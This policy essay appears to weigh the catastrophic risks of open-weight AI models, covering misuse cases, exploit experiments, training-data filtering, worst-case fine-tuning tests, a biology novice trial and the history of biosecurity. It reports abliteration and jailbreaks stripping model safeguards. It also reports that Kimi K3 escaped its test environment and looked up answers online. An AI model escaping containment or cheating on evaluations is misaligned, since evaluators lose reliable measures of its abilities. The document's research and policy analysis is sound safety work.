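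The largest count comes from the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, which in 2023 found more than 20,000 AI-generated images posted in one month to a single dark-web forum for child abuse material. It examined about 11,000 of them and judged nearly 3,000 criminal. Offenders favoured open models, which they could run privately and without filters. This shows that some people choose open models because their use can't be monitored. The harm is terrible, but it is a different kind from the mass-casualty attacks at issue here.

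Reported cases are a poor guide to actual misuse. If 100 criminal groups used downloaded models and investigators identified the model in 2 per cent of cases, the public record would show two cases. If another 20 groups used closed models and the companies caught half of them, it would show ten, even though five times as many groups used open models. These invented figures illustrate a real difference in visibility. The victim of a break-in may find malicious code but rarely learns whether a model wrote it, or which one.

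The absence of a catastrophe so far is also weak evidence, because the models that could contribute to one are new. Meta published its first Llama model in 2023, so three years without disaster are some evidence about models of that strength, but GLM-5.3 has been public for only a little over three months. Security researchers were already worried about its predecessor, which Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) described as rivalling leading closed models at about half the running cost. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, expects criminals to start renting such models to one another, as they already trade malware and stolen passwords. Prices make this forecast plausible. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI's tests cost $12.50 each with Claude Opus 4.5 and 28 cents with DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open model.

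### Research, outside audits and defence

Publishing weights has also produced benefits that bear on catastrophic risk, most clearly research on how models work. AISI says that some safety research, including part of its own transparency team's, requires access to weights. Much of what researchers know about refusals comes from such work. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) examined 13 open chat models and found in each one the single direction that abliteration removes. The finding explained why refusal training is so fragile, but it also made abliteration possible.

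Open weights also make outside audits easier. By the end of October, at least five groups had published tests of GLM-5.3: CAISI, Japan's institute, Epoch AI, the security firm Irregular and Anthropic, a competitor of the model's developer. Fasano and colleagues got past its safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time with simple techniques that failed against Anthropic's own protected models. Irregular found that the model completed 3 of 13 complex simulated attacks at least once, the best result the firm had seen from an open model, and that it repeatedly ignored instructions in separate tests (AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026)).

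These audits came after the weights were public, when a bad result could no longer stop the release. Z.ai had held the weights back for about two weeks for its own safety tests, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. A longer delay would have allowed more outside testing.

Defenders also use open models. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help fight off an OpenAI agent that had broken into the company. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports both his argument and an objection from Henry Papadatos of the safety group SaferAI, who calls it overstated. Papadatos says hospitals cannot adapt within a week, as ransomware gangs can.

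Closed access can also help defenders who are given it. Anthropic first released Mythos Preview only to trusted partners, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Saxe complains that this left most defenders without the best tool while attackers were free to use GLM-5.2. The complaint is fair for a security firm that could have used Mythos but had no access, but weaker for a hospital that doesn't have enough staff to fix vulnerabilities, whichever model finds them.

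### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP is a programming language that runs an estimated 70 per cent of websites. On 21 October 2026 its maintainers released urgent fixes for two critical flaws, known as PHP2Shell, that could let an attacker run commands on a web server. Constantin (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell* that security researchers found the flaws in audits with OpenAI and Google models. OpenAI said frontier AI had found the problem before attackers did.

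*PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) draws on a statement by the PHP Foundation, the nonprofit that supports the language. An outside audit had reported one of the flaws in 2024. Every available repair threatened to break existing websites or create a new weakness, nobody knew of a way to take over a server with the flaw, and the few engineers who understood that part of the code had other work. The repair stalled and restarted for months. In August 2026, a review by AI companies drew serious attention to both flaws. At least for the older flaw, the AI's contribution seems to have been proof that it was dangerous.

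Defenders then had about two months' head start, but nearly lost it at the end, when word leaked and the foundation had to publish earlier than planned. *How the security community found the PHP flaws but stumbled* (Krazit, 2026) likewise distinguishes the successful search from the troubled disclosure. Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline on the day of the repair. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) recounts that the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily limited access to theirs.

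By 26 October attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but nobody had reported mass attacks, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026). That may have changed by 4 November, when Ferreira's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026) appeared under a headline describing an attack that "ravages servers". The attackers could have used an open model, a closed one or none.

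An experiment on Firefox shows why open models matter in such a race even when closed ones find the flaws first. Mozilla publishes repairs to the browser's code before it ships them to users. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, which Epoch AI published in late October, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave the open model GLM-5.3 the published repairs and had it work backwards to the flaws. It built working attacks on six recent Firefox releases for about $1,000 each. The attacks could have stolen files and saved passwords from a user who merely loaded a malicious page.

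It is much easier to identify a flaw from the patch that fixes it than to find it in millions of lines of code. An open model can therefore be months behind at finding flaws and still be good enough to attack anyone who has not yet updated. The lag gives defenders time to find flaws first, but once they publish a patch, users may have only days to install it. Faster updates would help against every attacker and would not require agreement about who may build AI.

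### The policy dispute of autumn 2026

By September 2026, the American government had "debated a ban and declined it", in Mozilla's words. A ban on American releases would have left Chinese companies free to publish and could not have recalled GLM-5.3. The federal review of new frontier models also reportedly excludes American open models. Since then, the debate has been about which other controls could work and whether the United States should publish more strong models itself.

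Export controls are one possible response. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreigner access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5, including foreigners living in the United States. Anthropic could not check every customer's nationality, so it switched off both models worldwide. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that such controls cannot restrain weights that are already public and can work only at the right chokepoints, such as chip sales, access to closed models, and the cloud companies that host large open models. Access to closed models matters because rivals can train their own models on the answers, a technique called distillation. Hosts matter because few users own the hardware to run a large open model. Rules for hosts would catch careless criminals but miss those who rent from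 the illicit services that Saxe predicts.

The June order also strengthened the case for sovereignty. A foreign ministry or hospital that relied on Fable 5 lost it overnight because of a decision in Washington, but would have kept a model whose weights it held. Mozilla makes a similar argument with less dramatic examples, such as a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori and licenses them so that the recordings stay with the communities that gave them. Each time the United States cuts off a closed model, other countries have more reason to adopt Chinese open ones or build their own. A restriction meant to slow the spread of a capability may therefore speed it up. The sovereignty argument supports holding a copy of some good model, but most ministries do not need one that can break into a power grid.

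Others want the United States to compete in open-weight models. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) proposes that the government promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open models meet set performance and safety standards. Agencies would favour these models when buying AI, and the leading companies would sell smaller laboratories the right to distil their models. Hedlin expects American researchers to find better ways of removing dangerous abilities and to share them with China, as the United States once shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union. Having strong open models of its own would also make the United States more credible when it proposed limits on all countries' open models.

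Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) suggests requiring the leading companies to publish capable open-weight models in return for an antitrust exemption from Congress. The companies want the exemption so that they can cooperate against security threats, including the theft and distillation of their models. They would have to publish the open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each had passed an independent risk evaluation.

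Both plans are weak against misuse because an attacker will pick whichever available model has the fewest protections, so a safer American model does not make a Chinese one less dangerous. It could still lower the risk indirectly if Chinese developers copied its safeguards, or if it drew away enough users to reduce demand for riskier models. Moonshot has already removed material on cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

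The plans also differ in how much new risk they might create. Hedlin wants open models at the frontier. Selling distillation rights would help developers get there, which would shorten the lag that defenders depend on. The Manhattan Institute's schedule could apply to older models. If a company published a model no stronger than the best Chinese open model at the time, and just as hard to adapt for harm, it would add little to what attackers already have. By Raschka's measure, Amazon Ergo met the first condition, since it was about three months behind Kimi K3.1 Pro.

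The independent evaluators would have to be able to stop a release. A company that had to release a model to the public every six months or lose its legal safe harbour would press them to pass each model. The law could remove that pressure by letting a company keep its safe harbour when a model fails the evaluation.

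## Experiments and forecasts on safeguards and biological misuse

Anyone deciding whether a developer may publish a model's weights would want to know whether the model's safeguards will last, and how much it would help an attacker if they failed. Researchers have tested safeguards against misuse in biology and hacking. This section's evidence on how much models help attackers covers only biology, where a trial with beginners and forecasts by experts support different conclusions.

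### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of a model

Refusal training leaves hazardous knowledge in a model's weights, but filtering the training data can keep the model from learning it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) from AISI, Oxford University and EleutherAI, a nonprofit that trains open models, tested how well filtering works. They trained several language models from scratch on the same collection of text, with and without material on biological threats. To avoid handling real weapons information, they used biology that is harmless in itself but close to what a weapon maker would need to know.

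The filter had two stages. The first searched for keywords that another language model had drawn from about 24,000 documents on hazardous biology. More than 90 per cent of the training documents passed this stage. In the second, a small model trained on expert-labelled examples checked the rest, separating hazardous documents from ordinary biology. Filtering used less than 1 per cent of the computing that went into training. The strictest version skipped the second stage and removed every document with suspicious keywords, 8 to 9 per cent of the total.

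O'Brien and colleagues then gave the models a multiple-choice exam on hazardous biology. A model can score 46 per cent on the standard version by always picking the longest of the four answers, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version in which the model had to judge each answer separately, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it. On tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading, the filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered model.

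The effect also lasted longer than that of other safeguards. Safeguards that developers add after the main training usually fail within several hundred steps of further training, where a step is one small adjustment of the weights. The filtered models still lacked most of the hazardous knowledge after 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. Further training on harmless text did not give them this knowledge either, though it quickly broke the best of the rival safeguards. This durability matters because a company that adapts an open model to its own documents could otherwise remove the model's protection without noticing.

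But 300 million tokens is only about 0.05 per cent of the models' original training text, and O'Brien and colleagues say that an attacker who could run a hundred training steps could run thousands at little extra cost. They expect good training material to be harder to obtain. The harmless substitute they used cost more than $200,000 to develop, and a dangerous collection would require rarer expertise. Nobody yet knows how much dangerous material an attacker would need.

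The main weakness of filtering is that the model can still use hazardous information that a user supplies or it finds with a search tool. When the exam questions came with a passage containing the answer, the filtered models did well. Circuit breaking, a second safeguard that scrambles how the model processes hazardous topics, prevented this. The two safeguards worked better together than either did alone, but no defence in the study withstood the strongest combination of attacks. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right article could read it without the model, though this is less reassuring if that person is a novice who needs the model to explain it.

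Filtering may also work less well on a frontier model. The models in the experiment had 6.9 billion parameters and were weaker than many others of their size. A frontier model might infer some of the missing facts from the science left in its training data. A multiple-choice exam also can't show whether a model could guide someone through a laboratory procedure. Removing more data also makes a model less useful for science, as Arc found when it left viruses out of Evo 2.

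*Deep Ignorance* is good evidence that public and civil society builders can improve safety without working at the frontier. At the usual six operations per parameter per token, each model took about 2 × 10²² operations to train, so the largest grant in Britain's open call would be enough to train almost 90 of them. Some of the tests ran on Britain's Isambard cluster. Several companies had said that they filtered their training data, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none had published exactly what it removed or how well the filtering worked. O'Brien's team released its own models and code and withheld only the text it had filtered out. The builders of a fully open model could do the same and still publish all the text the model was trained on.

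### OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI released two open-weight models, called gpt-oss. Before the release, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, trained private copies of the larger model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. They assumed a skilled attacker who could spend at least a million dollars on computing but could not train such a model from scratch. They used OpenAI's best training methods, which few attackers would have.

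The altered gpt-oss model stayed below OpenAI's "High" level, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI had already placed its closed model o3 below that level. The altered model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. The two did about equally well on further tests by SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks. In hacking, neither could complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisory group reviewed the tests and agreed that the altered model did not reach "High" in either field.

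Wallace and colleagues also estimated the marginal risk by comparing gpt-oss with open models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. On most of the biology tests, at least one of these models already did about as well as the version OpenAI planned to release. They concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability. This may be an overestimate, because they trained their own model to be harmful but tested the others without such training.

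Other weaknesses in the tests could have made gpt-oss look safer than it was. The training sets were small, the tools were simple, and nobody tried to restore the hazardous text that OpenAI had filtered out. Some scores were uncertain by several percentage points. Better methods for drawing out a model's abilities may also appear after the developer has released it and can no longer withdraw it.

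OpenAI roughly halved several sets of biology data for gpt-oss, but the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model with similar general ability and no such reduction. This seems at first to conflict with *Deep Ignorance*, for which O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove every relevant document. The likely explanation is that halving the data leaves most facts in place, since a fact usually appears in many documents. If so, a developer who filters only partially gets little protection.

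A low marginal risk is also not enough to justify every release. Like Bengio and colleagues, Wallace and colleagues warned that small increases in risk can add up over a series of releases. They expected that even small open models might eventually reach "High" at the current pace of progress. Models' hacking abilities have since improved quickly, as the outside tests of GLM-5.3 showed.

Few public builders could run a test like OpenAI's, which takes a large computing budget and people who know how to draw out a model's full capabilities. A university would have to pay for both from a fixed grant. The Apertus team did the cheaper part when it tested copies without refusals. AISI has the staff and computing time to run the expensive part for public and nonprofit builders before they publish. The builders would have to give AISI the weights early and be willing to act on a bad result.

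### Moonshot's cuts to Kimi K3.1 Pro

The Chinese company Moonshot has tried removing dangerous material from the training data of a much stronger model. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a version of Kimi K3 with substantially more training. According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the company noticed that the model's ability to exploit software flaws rose steadily during this extra training. It traced the rise to security-related text in the general training data and to security exercises among the practice tasks. For the open release, it removed both but kept the ordinary programming material.

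Moonshot measured the effect with its own test, in which a model gets the source code of a program with a recently disclosed flaw and three attempts to write a working attack. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports the results.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
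| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The extra training would have raised the score by about 57 points, and the cuts removed fewer than 10 of them. An attacker with several possible targets would hardly notice the difference. But without the cuts, Kimi K3.1 Pro would have beaten DeepSeek's model on this test. The released version comes second, so on this skill the release added little to what attackers could already get from an open model.

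This was roughly Moonshot's aim. The company does not want its open weights to extend what AI can do in hacking, and says K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. It also argues that capability should spread gradually and that open access helps people who check old software for flaws. A rule like this leaves a short time to adapt, but still lets open models become as dangerous as closed ones a few months later.

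Filtering training data probably works better against biological misuse than against hacking. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering suits precise knowledge that comes from a small share of the training documents. It has worked poorly against general tendencies, such as writing abusive text or trying to comply with harmful requests. Facts about making a pathogen are precise knowledge of this sort, while writing an attack on a program depends mostly on understanding programs, which a coding model has to learn anyway. This difference is fortunate because biology is where defenders would find it hardest to recover from a mistake.

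Removing hacking material also does not stop a model from behaving badly during a task. Constantin reports that in August, Kimi K3 escaped from the closed environment where it was taking a test and looked up the answers online.

Moonshot's staged releases leave time for outside tests, although it promised K3.1 Pro's weights within two weeks of announcing the model. The British and American governments used a similar interval to test K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights, and found K3 well below the newest frontier models at hacking. If the same evaluators had access to versions of a model trained with and without the cuts, they could use their own tests to check how much the cuts achieve.

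### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

All these tests measure what a model can do, but a person making a biological weapon would also need skills that are hard to learn from text. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether AI helps beginners acquire those skills. The 153 participants, recruited around Boston, were mostly undergraduates and had little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus they tried to produce was harmless.

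Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 people to two groups. One group of 76 had only the internet, with AI tools blocked. The other 77 people also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Everyone received four hours of training in using AI before learning which group they were in. The researchers set goals, such as keeping human cells alive through several rounds of growth, but gave no instructions. Participants had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Those judging the results did not know who had used AI.

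Only four people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five without it (6.6 per cent) completed all three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. A difference of one person is very weak evidence about AI's effect. The 95 per cent confidence interval ranges from a success rate about a quarter as high with AI to one 2.6 times as high. If about 66 of 1,000 similar beginners finished without AI, that range would mean 16 to about 170 finishing with it.

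Partial results suggest that AI helped somewhat. In the cell-growing task, 69 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of the internet group, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. The difference in success rates just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, but met it among people who attended nearly every session. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. When the researchers combined results from all the tasks, their best estimate was that AI makes success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this combined analysis after the trial, once they knew how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they had planned.

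The participants' experience helps explain why strong models made so little difference. When participants had to choose DNA fragments, the models often gave them wrong sequences and materials, and beginners may not have known enough to spot the errors. People who used AI more did no better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because physical techniques are easier to learn by watching. Over the eight weeks, the AI group became less confident in AI's help, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them.

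The trial was too small for such a difficult task. If AI had doubled the odds of finishing, Hong and colleagues would have had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting it. By a standard calculation, they would have needed more than 300 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance. The lack of a significant result is therefore weak evidence that AI gave no help, though AI is very unlikely to have increased the odds tenfold.

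Participants had an easier task than a real attacker in some ways, because they had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials or combine the tasks into one project. But they worked only four hours a day and could not study at home, whereas a determined attacker could keep trying for years. The trial also did not include people with some training, who are better able to catch a model's mistakes and may benefit more from AI than complete beginners do.

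Mid-2025 models are also a poor guide to those of late 2026. The newest models are much more capable, and Hong and colleagues note that specialised biology systems had already reduced the kinds of sequence errors that held participants back. People have become more practised at using AI, and laboratory robots could take over some of the manual work. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their figures as a worst-case estimate.

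The trial compared AI with no AI, so it did not measure the effect of open weights or of having more developers. But the models had their safety classifiers off, so the results are a better guide to the effect of an unprotected open model of the same ability than to that of the companies' ordinary products. Open models trailed closed ones by months rather than years, so anyone can probably now download a model at least as good as those the participants used. The trial suggests that access to such models alone has not made it easy for beginners to build a virus.

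### Forecasts of an AI-enabled epidemic

Researchers can't measure the risk of a catastrophe by experiment, so they have asked experts to estimate it. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a 2025 study of 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 general forecasters with strong records. They estimated the chance that people would accidentally or deliberately cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000. The median expert put it at 0.3 per cent a year. That median rose to 1.5 per cent if AI reached several levels of ability, including matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting.

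If the annual risk stayed at 0.3 per cent, the chance of at least one such epidemic in a decade would be about 3 per cent. At 1.5 per cent a year, it would be about 14 per cent. Nobody can check these estimates against experience, because even the higher one implies an epidemic only about once in 67 years. They also depend on how much the experts assume a model with a high test score would help a real attacker.

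*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* tries to convert test results into an estimate of risk from people acting alone, using historical cases, expert opinion and comparisons with similar events. It estimates that if AI raised the share of science graduates able to make a pathogen as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points, and also helped them plan an attack, the yearly chance of an epidemic would rise from 0.15 to 1 per cent. The report equates this to 12,000 extra expected deaths a year, which implies that an average epidemic would kill about 1.4 million people.

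An increase of 10 percentage points is near the top of the confidence interval in Hong and colleagues' trial, where AI would raise completion from 6.6 to about 17 per cent. The two figures measure different things, since the trial's tasks were simpler than making influenza and most participants had not graduated. Still, the comparison shows that an effect that a small trial can't reliably detect could matter a great deal if many people made the attempt.

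The experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's study also forecast the risk with two kinds of protection in place. Developers would keep the most capable models closed and strengthen their safeguards against jailbreaks, and governments would require companies that make DNA to order to screen orders and customers. With both measures, the median forecast fell from 1.5 to 0.4 per cent, only slightly above the starting point, so the experts thought most of the added risk was avoidable.

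### Where the trial and the forecasts disagree

Forecasters have erred in both directions. Before the laboratory trial, specialists and expert forecasters predicted that 12 per cent of the internet group and 27 per cent of the AI group would complete the core tasks. Both groups did worse than predicted, and the large benefit expected from AI did not appear. In the epidemic study, most participants thought that AI would not surpass human experts on the virology test until after 2030, but SecureBio's testing showed that it already had. Other forecasters may have overestimated how much a model that could surpass experts on the test would help a beginner.

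This suggests that 1.5 per cent overestimates the risk from the models of 2025, at least if most of that risk was supposed to come from beginners. Hong and colleagues chose the models for their trial partly by their scores on the same virology test. If access to a model that passes the test were enough to make beginners dangerous, more of the beginners in the trial should have finished. The trial does not refute the forecast, because the forecast had other conditions too, and trained people might have accounted for much of the risk the experts had in mind.

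The trial also does not show that the risk has stayed at 0.3 per cent. The forecasters' mistake about the virology test suggests that abilities they considered distant may arrive early. A model that can design a procedure, watch a beginner through a camera and correct each error would provide a different kind of help from the chatbots of 2025. Results from those chatbots should not reassure a government that is deciding whether to release such a model.

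DNA screening, one of the two protections in the forecasts, works whichever model an attacker uses and whoever built it. The other, strong safeguards on closed models, protects people only until an equally helpful open model exists. As open models improve, screening will have to provide more of the protection the experts hoped for, unless developers can keep the dangerous knowledge out of those models.

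A better trial could test that alternative. Researchers could give one group only the internet and a second a closed model with its normal safeguards. The third and fourth groups could use equally capable open models without refusals, but only the third group's model would be trained on filtered data. Comparing the last two groups would show whether filtering works as well against people as it does on multiple-choice exams. Comparing the second and fourth would show how much an unfiltered open release adds to what attackers can already do. Governments that pay for public builders could fund such trials regularly, because results will soon be outdated as new models appear.

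## What the history of biosecurity suggests

Trials can measure how much a model helps a beginner, but they can't show what happens over decades when a government gives many institutions a dangerous capability. The closest precedent is American biodefence. After someone mailed anthrax spores to politicians and journalists in 2001, the federal government paid universities, state agencies and its own laboratories to work with dangerous pathogens in order to improve the country's defences against them. Supporters of public AI similarly argue that giving more institutions a dangerous capability helps a country defend itself. Critics of both policies worry that each new laboratory could have a leak.

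### The expansion after the anthrax letters

The letters killed five people and made 17 others ill. Federal spending on civilian biodefence rose from roughly $600 million in the 2001 financial year to more than $4 billion in 2002. Much of the new research needed high-containment laboratories, which are those at the top two of four biosafety levels (BSL). BSL-3 laboratories handle agents that can spread through the air and kill, such as the tuberculosis bacterium. BSL-4 laboratories are airtight and handle life-threatening agents with no vaccine or treatment, such as the Nipah virus.

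The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, published detailed figures in 2009. The table uses those from the main federal register of institutions that hold "select agents", which are pathogens and toxins listed as especially dangerous.

| | 2004 | 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions with BSL-3 laboratories | 150 | 242 |
| BSL-3 laboratories | 415 | 1,362 |
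| – at universities | 120 | 474 |
| – federal | 130 | 395 |
| – state and local | 118 | 295 |
| – private nonprofit | 28 | 125 |
| – commercial | 19 | 73 |
| People cleared for access | 8,335 | 10,365 |
| Inspectors | 25 | 28 |
| Budget for oversight | $14.2 million | $12.1 million |

Companies played little part in this expansion. In 2008 governments, universities and nonprofits ran about 95 per cent of the laboratories, and universities had added the most. Some of the early rise may reflect late registration, since the rules took full effect only in November 2003.

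Each agency paid for the high-containment laboratories it thought it needed, and nobody planned the total number. In 2009, GAO found no assessment of how many the country required. GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2013) reported that there was still none, and that none of the 12 federal agencies surveyed was responsible for counting all the laboratories. Oversight also fell behind, as the number of registered BSL-3 laboratories per inspector rose from about 17 in 2004 to 49 in 2008.

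### Bruce Ivins and the risk from insiders

In 2008 the FBI alleged that the anthrax letters came from inside the biodefence programme. It named Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who had worked for 28 years at the Army's infectious disease institute at Fort Detrick, Maryland, and had helped develop an anthrax vaccine. The Justice Department closed the case in 2010, concluding that Ivins had acted alone. According to the official summary, quoted in Harvard National Security Journal (2010), investigators had traced the spores to a single batch that Ivins created and maintained. Investigators also said that he had worked late nights in the laboratory around the time of both mailings and could not adequately explain why.

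No court tested this evidence, because Ivins died by suicide in July 2008, before prosecutors brought charges. Other staff may have had access to the same flask of spores. In February 2011 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences found that the genetic evidence was consistent with the flask being the source but did not prove it. The Justice Department and the FBI maintained in a reply, included in the department's *Amerithrax Documents*, that the case rested on the whole investigation and not on the science alone.

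If the FBI was right about Ivins, the Army's checks on its staff failed. He kept a security clearance, passed a lie detector test about the attacks, and analysed some of the posted spores for the investigation. In November 2007 the institute both barred him from its high-containment laboratories and certified him under a programme meant to confirm that staff were reliable. GAO cites a federal advisory board that found little evidence that such programmes can identify dangerous insiders in advance.

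The case is weaker evidence about the effect of adding laboratories. The attack came before the new laboratories existed, and Fort Detrick had for decades been one of only two American sites with BSL-4 laboratories. This suggests that even a few elite government laboratories can produce an attacker. GAO also notes that Ivins would be the only rogue insider in some 60 years, out of several thousand people with similar opportunities. One case is not enough to estimate a rate, though GAO expects the risk to grow with the number of people who have the skills.

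### Escapes from laboratories abroad

Other countries have expanded their high-containment laboratories too. The Japan Times (2023) reported that 69 BSL-4 laboratories were operating, under construction or planned, up from 25 about a decade earlier. Most of the new construction is in Asia, and about three quarters of the working laboratories are in cities, according to King's College London's *Global BioLabs Report 2023*. GAO's *Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2026) found that by early 2026, 19 countries and Taiwan had working BSL-4 laboratories and four more countries were planning or building them. It also found that written rules in Australia, Canada and China included most of the extra precautions that American rules require for high-risk agents, but GAO did not check whether the precautions were enforced.

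The SARS virus escaped from laboratories at least three times soon after the 2003 epidemic ended. A student in Singapore caught it in September 2003, a military researcher in Taiwan caught it in December, and neither passed it on. In spring 2004, an outbreak that began at the national virology institute in Beijing infected nine people and killed one. All three laboratories belonged to public bodies. Health workers could stop these outbreaks partly because people with SARS mostly become infectious after they fall ill. A virus that spreads before symptoms appear would be much harder to contain.

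In August 2007 the virus that causes foot-and-mouth, a livestock disease that rarely affects people, escaped from a site at Pirbright in southern England. A public research institute and a private vaccine company shared the site and its drains, and investigators concluded that the virus had probably leaked from a damaged pipe. The two organisations had disagreed about who should maintain it. The government department that licensed the site was also one of the institute's main customers. A public AI laboratory that trains models on a company's machines could similarly disagree with the company about who must repair a security flaw, and a ministry that paid for the laboratory would have a conflict of interest in inspecting it.

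Secrecy can hide a pathogen's escape for years. In 1979 anthrax from a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the Russian government admitted a military cause only in 1992. A secret AI laboratory would also be well placed to hide an accident, whether a company or a state ran it.

### Accidents per laboratory

Nobody knows what fraction of laboratory accidents is discovered and reported. At Texas A&M University in February 2006, a worker caught brucellosis, a bacterial disease, while helping with an experiment for which the university had not trained her. Federal inspectors visited 13 days later and noticed nothing, because she did not yet have symptoms. Doctors first thought she had flu, and it took about two months to confirm the real cause. The university then failed to report the case, which became public a year later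 when a watchdog group obtained documents under the state's freedom of information law.

Follow-up inspectors found that other workers had raised antibodies to a second dangerous pathogen, which suggested exposure. Texas A&M argued that such an exposure should count only if the person developed symptoms. GAO notes that about half of the people infected with that pathogen never do. AI developers could avoid reporting in the same way if they were allowed to decide whether an AI agent that briefly left its test environment had "escaped".

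Reporting rules also leave gaps. The select agent rules do not cover every dangerous pathogen. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of medical research, has safety guidelines for work with modified or synthetic genetic material at institutions it supports. A draft policy would extend reporting to unmodified agents that cause human disease (NIH, 2026). The first annual data on select agent laboratories cover 2015 (CDC, *Federal Select Agent Program first annual report released*, 2016), so there is no comparable series for the years of fastest growth.

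The Federal Select Agent Program's *2024 FSAP Annual Report Infographic* (2025) describes a "small number" of incidents in 2024, none of which significantly threatened public health or farming. But a regulator has some interest in saying that its own system works, and The Scientist reported that GAO found a lack of independent oversight in 2017.

Judging whether laboratories have become safer requires the number of accidents per laboratory per year; even a complete count of accidents would not be enough. If accidents doubled while the number of laboratories tripled, each laboratory would be safer on average, but the public would face more accidents. If each BSL-3 laboratory had one chance in 10,000 of a serious escape each year, the yearly chance of at least one escape would be about 4 per cent with the 415 laboratories of 2004 and 13 per cent with the 1,362 of 2008. To keep it at 4 per cent,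 each laboratory would have had to cut its own risk by about 70 per cent.

Nobody can calculate the real rate for all laboratories. *Mapping Biosafety Level 3 Laboratories by Publications*, from Georgetown University's CSET, reports that no comprehensive list of BSL-3 facilities exists. Sources also define a laboratory differently. GAO's figure of 1,362 can include single rooms, while The Scientist's figure of 276 high-containment laboratories under the same regulator in 2017 probably counts institutions. Between 2004 and 2008, the number of registered laboratories more than tripled, but the number of people cleared rose by only 24 per cent. If accidents depend mainly on how many people handle pathogens, the added risk was far smaller than the laboratory count suggests.

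A rate based on ordinary accidents could also miss the rare accident that does the most harm. Scientists and governments still disagree about whether the Covid pandemic began with an infected animal or a laboratory accident. If a laboratory accident caused it, that accident did more harm than all the known laboratory escapes combined.

### What the new laboratories and spending achieved

Surveillance demonstrably improved. In October 2001, a Florida state laboratory identified the first anthrax case. The laboratory belonged to a network that federal officials had set up two years earlier. State public health agencies went from 69 BSL-3 laboratories in 2001 to 139 in 2003, and by 2009 every state had at least one. These laboratories let states test a suspicious powder or a sick patient without waiting for a federal laboratory.

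Biodefence money also paid for vaccines. The United States had supported a safer smallpox vaccine, later sold as Jynneos, for over a decade because it feared an attack. When mpox, a related disease, spread worldwide in 2022, doctors already had an approved vaccine to offer. The first widely approved Ebola vaccine began in a Canadian government laboratory with BSL-4 facilities. In a 2015 trial in Guinea, researchers found no Ebola cases ten or more days later among the people they vaccinated immediately. The public laboratory was necessary, but a drug company took over the final development and manufacturing.

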